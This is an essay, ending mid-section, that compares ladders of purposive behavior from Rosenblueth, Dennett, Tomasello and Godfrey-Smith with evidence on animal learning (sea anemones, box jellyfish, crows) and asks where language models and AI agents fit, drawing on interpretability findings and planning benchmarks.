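# Do AI Systems Fit Ladders of Purposive Behavior Drawn from Animal Minds?

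## What is a ladder of purposive behavior, and what does its order claim?

A ladder of purposive behavior ranks animals, machines or other systems by how capably they pursue goals. Its rungs usually run from inborn reflexes, through learning from reward, up to planning, language and shared norms. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly drawn up such ladders to explain how human minds could have evolved in small steps from creatures with nothing like them. More recently, people have also asked which rung AI systems have reached, since some now write, use tools and plan to some degree. That question assumes that the rungs come in an order, and theorists have meant several different things by that order.

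### Three ladders

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out an early ladder that covered machines from the start. It defined behavior broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and then repeatedly divided it in two. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy (a thrown stone is passive). Active behavior is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this test, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition to reach.

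Purposeful behavior then divides by whether it uses feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the movement while it is under way. A snake needs to see a frog before striking at it, but probably uses no feedback, since the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the muscles. An amoeba following a source and a cat chasing a mouse both use feedback, but the cat's behavior is also predictive, because it heads for where the mouse is going to be, while the amoeba heads for where the source is now. Prediction comes in orders. The cat extrapolates one path, a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, and an archer needs a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of the gap between humans and other mammals.

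A system ranks higher on this ladder when it makes richer use of signals from the goal, but it does not always perform better. A machine that steers by continuous feedback can overshoot, correct too hard and swing ever more widely until it misses, much as a patient with cerebellar damage spills a glass of water while lifting it to his mouth. The three authors also admitted that each of their splits picks out one feature arbitrarily, and that other classifications would work just as well for other purposes.

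The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) and developed it further in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Every floor uses the same mechanism, in which something generates candidates and something else weeds them out. Dennett asked where this mechanism operates.

- On the ground floor are Darwinian creatures. Mutation and recombination of genes generate whole organisms, the world tests them, and an individual's behavior stays as selection has left it.
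- Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, are not finished at birth. They generate actions, try them one by one, and repeat those that their inborn "reinforcers" favor.
- Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, try an action out in an inner model first, and so discard the worst options before risking them in the world. Popper's phrase for the advantage was that it "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
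- Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, furnish that inner model with tools that others have designed. Gregory's example of such a tool was a pair of scissors, which makes its user cleverer simply by being well made. Words are the most important case.

A creature ranks higher in the tower when more of the testing happens where it is safer or takes fewer resources. On the third floor, an inner model can weed out bad actions only if it holds a lot of information about the outer world, and Dennett insisted that there must be a non-miraculous explanation of how that information got there.

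The psychologist Michael Tomasello set out the third ladder in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) and summarized it in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024). He starts where the 1943 classification ended, with feedback control of the kind found in thermostats and self-driving cars, and adds further controllers. Goal-directed agents, which he traces to the first vertebrates and studies in lizards, have one tier of control. They perceive a situation and either act or hold back. Intentional agents, which he traces to the first mammals and studies in squirrels, also have an executive tier that represents several possible actions and chooses between them before acting. Metacognitive or rational agents, which he traces to the first great apes and studies in chimpanzees, have a further tier that monitors the executive one, so they can reconsider a decision when new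 information comes in.

His last step links individuals together, whereas the earlier steps added a controller inside a single individual. Early humans came to share agency, first with a partner in a joint activity and later with a whole group under common norms.

Tomasello's ladder and Dennett's both end in culture, but their middle levels differ. Learning from reward is a level of its own in Dennett's ladder but not in Tomasello's. A system could therefore look badly out of order on one ladder and much less so on the other.

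### Two levers

An example shows how Dennett's four creatures differ. A hungry creature faces two levers. Pressing the left one releases food, and the right one does nothing.

A Darwinian creature presses the left lever because its ancestors did. In a population whose members differ in their inborn tendencies, some might press the left lever, some the right, and some neither. Those that press the left lever eat and leave more offspring. After enough generations, nearly every newborn presses the left lever on first sight, though no individual has learned to do so.

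The Skinnerian creature starts out pressing more or less at random. In a simple textbook version of what follows, it keeps a number for each lever, starting at 0, and after every press moves that lever's number a fifth of the way towards the outcome, which counts as 1 for food and 0 for no food:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (outcome − old value)

Three presses on the left lever raise its number to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. The right lever's number stays at 0 however often the creature presses it. If the creature tends to press the lever with the higher number, it will soon press mostly the left one.

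A Popperian creature can press the correct lever on its first try if it knows something about the apparatus. Suppose it sees a rod running from the left lever to the hatch of the food store. It simulates both presses in its inner model, predicts that only the left one will produce food, and presses left.

The Gregorian creature learns which lever to press by reading a label, "left lever gives food". It need not have pressed any lever before or seen the rod, because someone else discovered what the lever does and wrote it down. Copying a neighbor's press would not make a creature Gregorian, because Dennett counts imitation as something humans share with some other animals and reserves the top level for creatures that think with designed tools.

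The four might be impossible to tell apart on film, since each walks up and presses left. Dennett makes the same point about a weaverbird and a child who build identical nests by identical steps, though what goes on in their brains has very little in common. He suggests telling such cases apart by changing the circumstances and watching what happens. In Dennett's favorite experiment, Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

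The equivalent for the levers is to rewire them so that the right one gives the food. The Darwinian creature keeps pressing left, and so do its descendants, until selection replaces them with creatures that press right. The Skinnerian creature presses left and gets nothing, so its number for that lever falls from 0.488 to 0.39 to 0.31, and eventually it tries the right lever and begins to switch. A Popperian creature that saw the rewiring switches at once. The Gregorian creature switches as soon as someone corrects the label, but if the label is all it has to go on, it keeps pressing left until then.

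In a version of this test for infants, eight-month-olds who have found a toy under one cloth will often search there again after watching someone hide it under a second cloth. Infants do not reliably avoid this mistake until around 11 months. Tomasello takes the error as a sign that young infants only decide whether to go for one option and do not yet weigh two against each other. This interpretation assumes that overcoming a strong habit requires attending to both alternatives.

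### Three claims about order

The simplest order a ladder can represent is the historical order, in which the lower capacity evolved before the higher one. Tomasello clearly means this, since he links each form of individual agency to the first members of an animal group. Dennett means it too, with reservations. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) called his four creatures "cartoons or caricatures" of real minds, but maintained that they illustrate innovations that "have to have evolved one way or another". He expected real animals to fall between the levels. For example, a rat that permanently avoids a food after one bout of sickness does better than a creature that needs many bad experiences, but it has only a crude substitute for an inner model, and an experimenter can easily trick it.

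The nested order is a claim about which capacities go together: every system with the higher capacity also has the lower one. Dennett's lecture of 1994 implies it, because he calls Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset" of Darwinian ones. He was not consistent about this. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, notes that Dennett mostly wrote as if the categories excluded one another, so that an animal would stop being Darwinian on becoming Skinnerian. The nested usage is more convenient, and one can always say "merely Darwinian" where a contrast matters. (Godfrey-Smith's larger complaint is that the upper floors do not form a tower at all.)

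A further claim is dependence, meaning that the higher capacity is built from the lower one or cannot work without it. Tomasello says that later forms "build on already existing forms", and his architecture makes the claim hard to avoid, because the executive tier would have nothing to supervise without the tier that acts. Dennett's tower also has a dependence near the bottom. A Skinnerian creature repeats behavior that is reinforced, but it cannot have acquired all of its reinforcers by the same kind of learning. Selection, or something that plays the same role, must first have made some things, such as food, reinforcing.

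According to the dependence claim, a capacity on a higher rung can't develop without the lower ones, and can't keep working without them. These two parts are worth separating because the first can be true without the second. For example, masons need a wooden frame to build an arch, but the arch still stands after they remove the frame.

A capacity may need a lower one while it develops but not afterward, so evidence about how a system acquired an ability doesn't by itself show what that ability depends on now.

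A ladder can make some of the three claims without the others. The 1943 classification is nested but not historical. It defines predictive behavior as a kind of feedback behavior, and feedback behavior as a kind of purposeful behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues made no claim about which kind evolved first, and their scheme would hold even if all the kinds had appeared at the same time.

If Tomasello's dates are right, human toddlers show that capacities can evolve in order without being nested. He argues that metacognitive agency evolved with the great apes and joint agency only later, with early humans. But children develop joint agency first, at 9 to 12 months, and metacognitive agency at 3 to 4 years. A two-year-old therefore has the capacity that evolved later but lacks the one that evolved earlier.

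Godfrey-Smith uses two kinds of learning as an example of nesting without dependence. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. In instrumental conditioning, the Skinnerian kind, it learns from the consequences of its own actions. All the animals known to have instrumental conditioning seem to have classical conditioning too, yet Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal could not have instrumental conditioning alone. There may be no such animal simply because classical conditioning is so useful and so easy to evolve. In the lever example, an animal with only classical conditioning could learn to expect food whenever the left lever happened to go down, but this would not make it press the lever.

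The difference between the claims matters a good deal for machines, because historical order describes a lineage to which engineered systems don't belong. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that no known organism rolls on wheels, and asked readers to imagine locomotives designed with legs and feet. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that efforts to make AI more human-like could benefit from studying biological agents and their evolution. The case for this is much stronger if the higher forms of agency depend on the lower ones than if they merely came later.

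### How a language model is made and used

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT completes with "chess". To produce a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

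Developers make such a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they show the network a large body of human writing and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next token better. They measure its error on each token as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This error is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Developers don't reward the network for achieving anything in this stage. They train it only to match what people wrote, although doing that well takes a good deal of information about the things people write about.

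Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces whole answers or attempts at a task, which are scored by a person, a second network that imitates people's preferences, or a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code works. The developers then adjust the weights so that attempts scoring above a baseline become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. This closely resembles the rule for the levers, which also compares an outcome with an expected value.

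After training, the weights normally stop changing. A deployed model uses the same weights to answer very many people, and a conversation doesn't change them unless the developers later use it to train a new version. Barandiaran and Almendros put this in terms drawn from theories of life and mind, writing that the model is not the product of its own activity and "is not even directly affected by it".

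The input does vary. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, and it holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Text in the window can change the model's behavior markedly, an effect researchers call in-context learning, but the change lasts only as long as the text remains there.

Developers turn a model into an AI agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. Many agents also keep notes in files, which the program can add to the context window days later, so information carries over between sessions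 even though the model's weights do not change.

Such an agent can handle the two levers. Given the label "left lever gives food" and a tool for pressing, it will very probably press left the first time. But it seems to have acquired its abilities in the wrong order for Dennett's tower, where creatures learned from reward long before any could use words. The language model was trained first on a culture's accumulated writing and then by reward, and reward stopped changing its weights once it was deployed. If someone rewires the levers, the record of failed presses in its context window may change what it does next, but its weights will stay the same. Food has also never been good for the agent. If the dependence claim is true of minds in general, a system with so much of the top floor and so little of the floors beneath it should be impossible, or its upper floors should be weaker than they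 look.

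## Do animals themselves fit the ladders?

Dennett and Tomasello drew their ladders from animals, so a machine with the higher capacities but not the lower ones is surprising only if animals with the higher capacities always have the lower ones too. Comparative psychologists have long doubted this. In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their field ranked living species on a scale leading up to humans and then treated the ranking as evolutionary history. Monkeys did not descend from rats; the two evolved on separate branches from a common ancestor. A difference between a living rat and a living monkey therefore does not by itself show which ability came first.

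Godfrey-Smith answers that a branching tree can still contain fixed sequences. He calls a structure tower-like if one cognitive mechanism must evolve before another, or at least always does, especially where animals keep both. Suppose mechanism X evolves early, and Y evolves later on several separate branches that already have X. No species then ranks above another overall, but an animal has Y without X only if its lineage lost X.

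On this reply, species need not form the single line that Hodos and Campbell objected to. The remaining claim concerns pairs of capacities, X and Y, and holds that an animal has Y only if its ancestors had X. A single animal with Y whose ancestors never had X would refute it.

### Learning without reward

Dennett's tower goes straight from Darwinian to Skinnerian creatures. Godfrey-Smith puts Humean creatures between them. These creatures learn which events go together through classical conditioning, even without reward. He names them after David Hume, who held that ideas that occur together in the mind tend to prompt one another.

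To show that this is a separate capacity, Godfrey-Smith imagines an animal that cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones but can still learn that one event comes shortly before another. If it freezes by instinct when a shadow passes over, and learns that a rustle comes before the shadow, it will then freeze at the rustle. Learning has changed only the timing of a response that came from natural selection. Freezing earlier may save the animal's life, though nothing in the animal registers that freezing did any good.

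Such an animal still couldn't learn to press a lever for food. To learn from a first accidental press, it would need a way to register the result and let that affect what it does next.

Classical conditioning also needs much simpler machinery than learning from consequences. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and at first only A can make C fire. If A and B respond to events that tend to occur together, B will often be active when C fires. If connections strengthen between neurons that are active at the same time, B alone will eventually be able to make C fire. Godfrey-Smith says that nothing this simple is enough for learning from consequences.

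Some specialists doubt that the two kinds of learning can be separated so neatly. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs points out that an experimenter can describe most learning situations either way, since a rat that presses a lever may be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food. Nematode worms present the same difficulty. They come to avoid food that has made them sick, which looks like learning from a bad result, but the taste may simply have come to predict a feeling of unease, which the worms already respond to by moving away. Godfrey-Smith grants that tests often can't tell the two kinds of learning apart but keeps the distinction in principle, which the reward-blind animal seems to justify.

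Classical conditioning also varies a good deal in sophistication. Balleine, Espinet and Gonzalez gave rats a sweetened orange-and-lime drink, then an unsweetened lime drink. These rats later preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweetened. They had apparently worked out that the sugar went with the orange, although they had not tasted orange since the first drink. The arrangement of three neurons could not do this, so two animals on the Humean rung may have little in common.

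### Which animals learn what

Godfrey-Smith bases his account of which animals have the two capacities on a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Their chart shows classical conditioning in nearly every group of bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, which include insects, worms, molluscs and vertebrates. Even the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn this way. The few gaps in the chart include millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts.

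Reports of instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, are much patchier. Experimenters had shown it in bees, crabs and crickets, among others, but had not reported it in spiders, wasps, millipedes or any worm. They had reported it in some molluscs but not others, and in no animals outside the bilaterians. If these reports are taken at face value, the animals that learn from reward are a strict subset of those that learn associations. The scattered distribution also suggests that instrumental conditioning evolved several times.

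There is better evidence that animals capable of learning from reward also learn associations than that many animals learn only associations. Experimenters had found learning of associations wherever they had found learning from reward, whereas the claim that many animals learn only associations rests on a lack of reports that they learn from reward. If someone taught a spider to work for food, the nested order would still hold, but the historical order would lose some support, because part of the reason for thinking that association came first is that more animals have it.

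Missing reports are weak evidence that an animal lacks a capacity, as Perry, Barron and Cheng acknowledged. An experimenter may have used the wrong stimuli, and journals are less likely to publish failures. How much a failed test should count depends on how likely it was to succeed if the animal had the capacity. Suppose a biologist starts by giving a species a 50% chance of having it. If the test detects the capacity in nine out of ten animals that have it, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%. If it detects only three in ten, the probability falls to 41%, and if nobody has run the test, it should stay at 50%. Godfrey-Smith treats absences as provisional evidence in well-studied species and as little more than a working assumption elsewhere.

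Dennett (2018) recommended taking the lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into clever behavior, but it would be a mistake to extend it to simple learning and assume that every untested animal is unable to learn.

Cnidarians, the group that contains jellyfish, corals and sea anemones, show how this can go wrong. In 2021 *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* concluded that these animals mostly do not learn associations. It cited failed attempts and a single positive report, on an anemone, that later work had not replicated. In the same year Cheng reviewed learning in cnidarians and found only a handful of tests for associative learning, all on anemones, so jellyfish had not been tested at all. Godfrey-Smith had written in a footnote that box jellyfish were the most likely candidates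 outside the bilaterians and that he didn't know whether anyone had looked.

Two experiments published in 2023 changed the evidence on whether animals fit the ladders. The first, reported in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis* (Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher, 2023), used small sea anemones, which have a diffuse net of nerves and no brain or eyes. Over 50 minutes, one group received 20 flashes of light, each together with a mild electric shock that makes the animal pull in its tentacles. A second group received the same lights and shocks at different times. When the experimenters switched on the light alone ten minutes later, 72% of the first group retracted, compared with 30% of the second (36 animals in each group). The figure was 11% for animals that had received only lights and 8% for those that had received only shocks.

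A computer that tracked body length in larger groups, and counted only contractions of more than a tenth, gave 49% against 24%. The size of the effect therefore depends on how retractions are scored, but by both methods they were about twice as common among the animals that had received light and shock together.

The second experiment used Caribbean box jellyfish, which are the size of a fingernail and have to steer around mangrove roots. According to Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain*, Jan Bielecki and his colleagues put them in tanks with three kinds of wall. The jellyfish never hit the walls with bold black and white stripes, which looked like nearby roots. They kept bumping into plain gray walls, which had no visible pattern. Gray and white stripes looked like roots far beyond the wall. The jellyfish hit these walls at first, but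 they began to keep clear after three to five bumps and were avoiding the walls successfully by the end of 7.5 minutes. Learning therefore required both a visible cue and some collisions.

Anders Garm, a senior member of the team, described this as operant conditioning on Science Friday's *Are Jellyfish Smarter Than We Think?* (2023). Cheng noted in a commentary, *Associative learning* (2023), that nobody had convincingly shown such learning in a cnidarian before. If Garm is right, learning from consequences is not confined to bilaterians.

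But the result is open to the same doubt as the nematodes' avoidance of bad food. The jellyfish may have learned that gray stripes predict a collision, and then responded to them with the turn that a collision triggers anyway. A further experiment makes this quite plausible. The team isolated the jellyfish's eye structures, each with about 1,000 neurons, and paired a view of gray bars with electrical pulses, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* adds that five training sessions were enough, and that the structure's pacemaker became no more responsive when the bars and pulses were not paired. A detached eye structure cannot steer away from a pulse, so its learning cannot have depended on the results of its own actions.

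The nesting holds on either reading, because the same species shows something close to classical conditioning. The historical order is less certain. The branches leading to jellyfish and to bilaterians separated perhaps 650 to 700 million years ago. If both kinds of learning go back to a common ancestor, the living animals on the two branches provide little evidence of which came first. Both kinds may also have evolved independently on each branch, a possibility Botton-Amiot and colleagues raise for associative learning.

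### Above trial and error

The next floor of Dennett's tower holds Popperian creatures, which test actions in an inner model. Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower becomes a network at this point, in which several capacities build on trial and error and none has to come before the others.

One such capacity is abstraction. Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects also chose the larger of a new pair, even though the smaller one was closer in size to the object they had learned to choose. Another is mapping, in which an animal keeps an inner representation of a layout and can use it to take shortcuts. Honeybees find their way home after disruptions that would defeat simpler methods, such as heading for one landmark. Octopuses hunt along long loops and often return to their dens from a different direction, which suggests a map but doesn't prove one. Other capacities are imitation, causal reasoning,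 and the ability to test an action offline, which probably builds on one or more of the others. Theorists dispute how much an animal must do to count as Popperian.

Godfrey-Smith tentatively describes how these capacities are spread among animals. Bees can map, abstract and imitate in some form, but may have no rich notion of cause. Octopuses may map and imitate with little use for abstraction. But showing that two capacities have no fixed order requires one animal with only the first and another with only the second. Most of his cases supply just one of these animals, and often nobody has confirmed that it lacks the other capacity.

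The best evidence for both halves comes from crows and children. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It might learn to expect fruit when the wind blows, or it might realize that it could shake the branch itself. Shaking the branch would be a causal intervention, a new action based on a connection the animal has only observed.

Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, tested for this ability with a clear plastic box. If a small block fell on a platform inside, the platform turned and released a reward. In one kind of trial, the experimenters left the block on a ledge above the platform with bait attached. When the subject pulled at the bait, it accidentally knocked the block down and saw the reward come out. In the other kind, the block lay in front of the box with no bait, so the subject had to pick it up and put it through the correct one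 of six holes to get the reward.

Five wild New Caledonian crows, a species that makes its own tools, each had 100 trials of both kinds. They got the reward every time the block was on the ledge, but never put it through a hole when it lay outside. In early trials some picked the block up and dropped it, but by the end none touched it. The movement was not too hard for crows to learn. The experimenters trained three others by rewarding each small step, from pushing the block to lifting it in, and all three learned the whole sequence, in about 112 trials on average.

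Of 22 children close to their second birthday, 16 put the block in and got their reward, a marble. One did so on the first trial, before seeing the platform work, and so can't have inferred the solution from watching. The other 15 needed about six trials, only half of which had the block outside the box. The experimenters examined 14 of these children in more detail. Five tried a wrong hole first and may have been using trial and error, but nine chose only the correct hole, far more than the one in six that chance would predict.

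This result alone would fit a ladder, with causal intervention one rung above the crows. But New Caledonian crows do better than children of up to seven on some other physical problems, which is harder to fit on a ladder. In these problems, the subject must raise the water in a tube by dropping in objects that sink rather than objects that float. Each species has abilities the other lacks, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that causal understanding is probably not a single mechanism.

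Five crows is a small sample, and the experimenters encouraged the children aloud to get the ball. In an earlier study by von Bayern and colleagues, crows that had pushed down a platform with their beaks later dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. So crows may fail only with connections they have watched but not felt through their own bodies. Taylor (2020) has since reviewed what he describes as growing evidence that the species cannot reason about unobservable causal mechanisms. This is still a conclusion about an ability the species lacks, but it rests on repeated tests of a well-studied animal, so it is much better supported than such conclusions about jellyfish were before 2023.

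If the network is roughly right, a machine that abstracts and imitates but cannot work out a causal intervention would not be missing a rung, because animals may well combine these abilities in the same way. It would be odd, though, for a machine to have any of these three abilities without being able to learn associations or learn from reward, because no known animal does.

Godfrey-Smith allows that further work might turn up one innovation behind several of these capacities, which would restore part of the tower.

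### Copiers and learners

A creature that simply imitates others can benefit from what they have found out, though this doesn't make it Gregorian. Godfrey-Smith calls such animals mimetic creatures. Imitation can evolve before inner testing does. Experimenters have reported it in red-footed tortoises and stingrays, neither of which is very social, and more controversially in an octopus. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, so imitation has probably evolved more than once.

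The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much social learning is ordinary associative learning in which the useful cue is another animal. If so, mimetic creatures may not need their own category, and imitation would rest directly on the lower rungs.

A 1989 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows what copying does and does not require. It begins with a population that learns the right behavior by trial and error, though the trials reduce fitness somewhat. A mutant then appears that skips the trials and copies whatever others are doing. The environment occasionally changes, which changes the right behavior.

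Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Let the right behavior be worth 1, and let learners always find it at a cost of 0.2, which leaves them with 0.8. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and all the old behavior becomes wrong. The first copier, surrounded by learners, is right nine times in ten and so averages 0.9, which beats 0.8. Copiers therefore spread. Once they make up a share q of the population, a copier's long-run chance p of being right is given by

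p = 0.9 × [(1 − q) + q × p]

because the individual it imitates is a learner with probability 1 − q and otherwise another copier, who is right only with probability p. With copiers at half the population, p is about 0.82. At nine in ten it is only 0.47, and the learners are doing much better. The two types balance where p equals 0.8, at about 56% copiers.

Average success at that point is 0.8, the same as before any copier appeared. Rogers proved that this result holds generally under some reasonable assumptions. Blind copying can spread because it benefits the copier, yet leave the population no better off.

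The model is relevant to the dependence claim because its higher capacity, copying, depends on the lower one, trial-and-error learning, but the two can belong to different individuals. The copier never learns by trial and error, and the model doesn't give it the ability to. Yet if no one in the population learned that way, copying would soon be worthless, because after the next change in the environment no one would have found the new right behavior for others to copy.

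## Where does a language model sit on Dennett's tower?

A deployed language model draws on what people have written, much as the copiers in Rogers's model rely on what others have found out by trial and error. It might belong at the top of Dennett's tower, because it works with words, or near the bottom, because nothing it does teaches it anything lasting, depending on how strictly one reads the requirements for each floor. Dennett left room for more than one reading when he compared his four creatures to "specs", which give only hints of how a mind might meet them.

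The answer also depends on whether one is placing a language model or an AI agent built from it. In an agent, the model runs inside a surrounding program, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. A harness can supply a capacity that the model lacks, so the model and the agent may belong on different floors.

### Robots on the tower

In *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore placed several kinds of small robot, all much simpler than a language model, on Dennett's tower. They classified the robots by their mechanisms and paid little attention to how clever the robots looked.

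The simplest were Copybots, wheeled robots that watched one another through a low-resolution camera and imitated the movements they saw. In one run, a robot traced a triangle and its partner miscopied it as an angular figure of eight. Two accurate copies of the mistake followed, so the figure of eight came to dominate the pair's shared memory. Winfield and Blackmore classed these robots as only Darwinian, because their designers had selected the design from many possible ones. A version that combined imitation with reinforcement learning was also Skinnerian. Neither version was Gregorian, although both imitated, because neither had an inner model.

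Other robots carried what Winfield and Blackmore call a consequence engine, a simulator that contains models of the robot and its surroundings and a copy of the robot's controller. Every half second, it typically generates 30 possible next actions, simulates 10 seconds of what would follow from each, and scores the outcomes. When two of these robots were sent towards each other, they usually passed without trouble, but about one time in five they both turned the same way and had to shuffle around each other, as people do in corridors. Winfield and Blackmore classed these robots as Popperian but not strictly Skinnerian, because the robots had not been given reinforcement learning.

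Storybots, the robots placed on the top floor, were still a proposal. One robot would say aloud a sequence it had simulated, such as "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall", and another would run that sequence in its own simulator. The basic version would clear its memory after every cycle and learn nothing, but its designers still counted it as Gregorian.

A robot with a consequence engine has the third floor without the second, so it is a counterexample to the nested order, at least for machines. Winfield and Blackmore ask whether robot intelligence might skip floors. The dependence claim holds up better, because someone had to program the part of the engine that determines which outcomes are good. In animals, inborn reinforcers and what the animal learns from them determine this.

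A language model is harder to classify this way. Engineers wrote the consequence engine and can point to it, but a language model's mechanisms formed during training, so researchers have to look for them. Test scores are a poor substitute for finding those mechanisms. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn that a model may pass a test by means quite different from those people use, and that failing a test does not prove the model lacks the underlying ability.

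### The two lower floors

Natural selection determines how Darwinian creatures behave. Strictly speaking, selection requires a population whose members reproduce, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of offspring, and language models don't reproduce. Developers set a model's weights by calculating which small changes would reduce its errors, whereas under selection, variants arise and the ones that do well persist. Godfrey-Smith recalls an old distinction between "selective" and "instructive" processes of learning or adaptation, and classes classical conditioning as instructive. Pretraining seems to be instructive too.

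On a lenient reading, a system qualifies if its designers chose one design out of many and then left it fixed. The Copybots qualified this way. Language models qualify just as easily, since companies try many versions and release a few. But toasters qualify too, so meeting this standard means very little.

A deployed language model fails the strict test for the Skinnerian floor. Godfrey-Smith says that consequences must do more than make an animal pull back when shocked or keep coming while rewarded. They must change its dispositions lastingly, so that it responds differently the next time it meets a situation of the same kind. Suppose a model presses the left lever ten times and gets nothing, and someone then opens a new session with the original instructions and no notes. The model will be exactly as likely to press left as it was at the start.

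Reward did change the weights during training, but that is part of the model's history, not something it can do now. A better argument for passing the model is that a record of failed presses in the context window can change what it does for the rest of the session. If "next time" can mean later in the same session, a deployed model at least partly passes.

### Two bars for looking ahead

Popperian creatures test actions before they perform them, though Dennett sometimes interpreted this requirement very loosely. Godfrey-Smith reports that Dennett would count any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter new actions rather than trying them blindly. Many animals meet that standard, including fish.

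Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett mishandled his own hierarchy here, since classical conditioning is already such a filter. The animal that freezes at a rustle does so because of past experience, but it has not considered what freezing would lead to. Godfrey-Smith requires that something inside the creature assess the consequences of an action. The tower is supposed to repeat one process at every level, generating candidates and testing them. If nothing inside the creature does the testing, the third floor has a filter but does not repeat that process. He assumes people meet this stricter requirement, and he is not sure any other animal does.

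Dennett later described an intermediate case, a rudimentary Popperian creature. He suggested that each option available to it arouses an immediate good or bad feeling, and that these feelings rank the options. The creature has something like an evaluation of each option, but the evaluation comes from past learning or an inborn bias rather than from predicting what would happen.

To meet the strict bar, a language model must have at least two options, work out where each would lead, and use the result to decide which one to act on. Producing a good option without this comparison isn't enough.

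Any working language model meets the lenient standard. Training has made it very unlikely to produce most of the things people would never write, and the preceding text narrows the possibilities further. If that standard is right, the question is settled and not very interesting. The stricter standard requires a closer look at each kind of evidence.

### A board and a rhyme

An inner test needs an inner model, and some networks have one. The network Othello-GPT learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers decoded the state of the board, tile by tile, from the network's internal activity. The researchers then altered that activity so that it represented an empty tile as occupied, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is much better evidence of an inner model than decoding alone, because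 a network can contain information without using it.

Li and colleagues (2021) obtained a weaker result with language models they had further trained on simple stories about beakers of colored liquid. They took a model's internal encoding of a story in which someone drains one beaker and replaced part of it with a piece from the encoding of a story in which someone drains another. The model then more often, though not always, continued the story as if both beakers were empty, which was not the case in either original story.

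These networks represent the current state of a situation, but neither experiment shows them comparing the consequences of different actions. Othello-GPT predicts which moves are legal, whether or not they are good. A player who always saw the board correctly but chose legal moves at random would have an inner model but would not use it to test which moves were better.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found something closer to planning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model produces one token at a time, it could have improvised most of the line and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

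The researchers found that at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second, it already had internal activity representing "rabbit" and other activity representing "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green" and changed the earlier words to lead up to it.

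So the model chose an ending in advance and wrote towards it. This is a kind of foresight, and it is hard to explain if the model only ever picks a plausible next word with no regard for later ones. It is much less clear whether the model tested anything. Two candidates were active and the model used one, but the experiment does not show that it worked out the line each would require and compared the results. It may have used "rabbit" simply because a carrot in the first line made that word the stronger association. In that case, the process resembles Dennett's ranking by feeling, in that the model makes a good first guess at the last word and then writes competently towards it.

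### Plans and written reasoning

Planning benchmarks involve longer problems. In Blocksworld, a puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades, the solver must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers, solved 97.8% of 600 such problems. When the researchers renamed everything, calling one action "attack" and another "feast", but kept the rules the same, the model's score fell to 52.8%.

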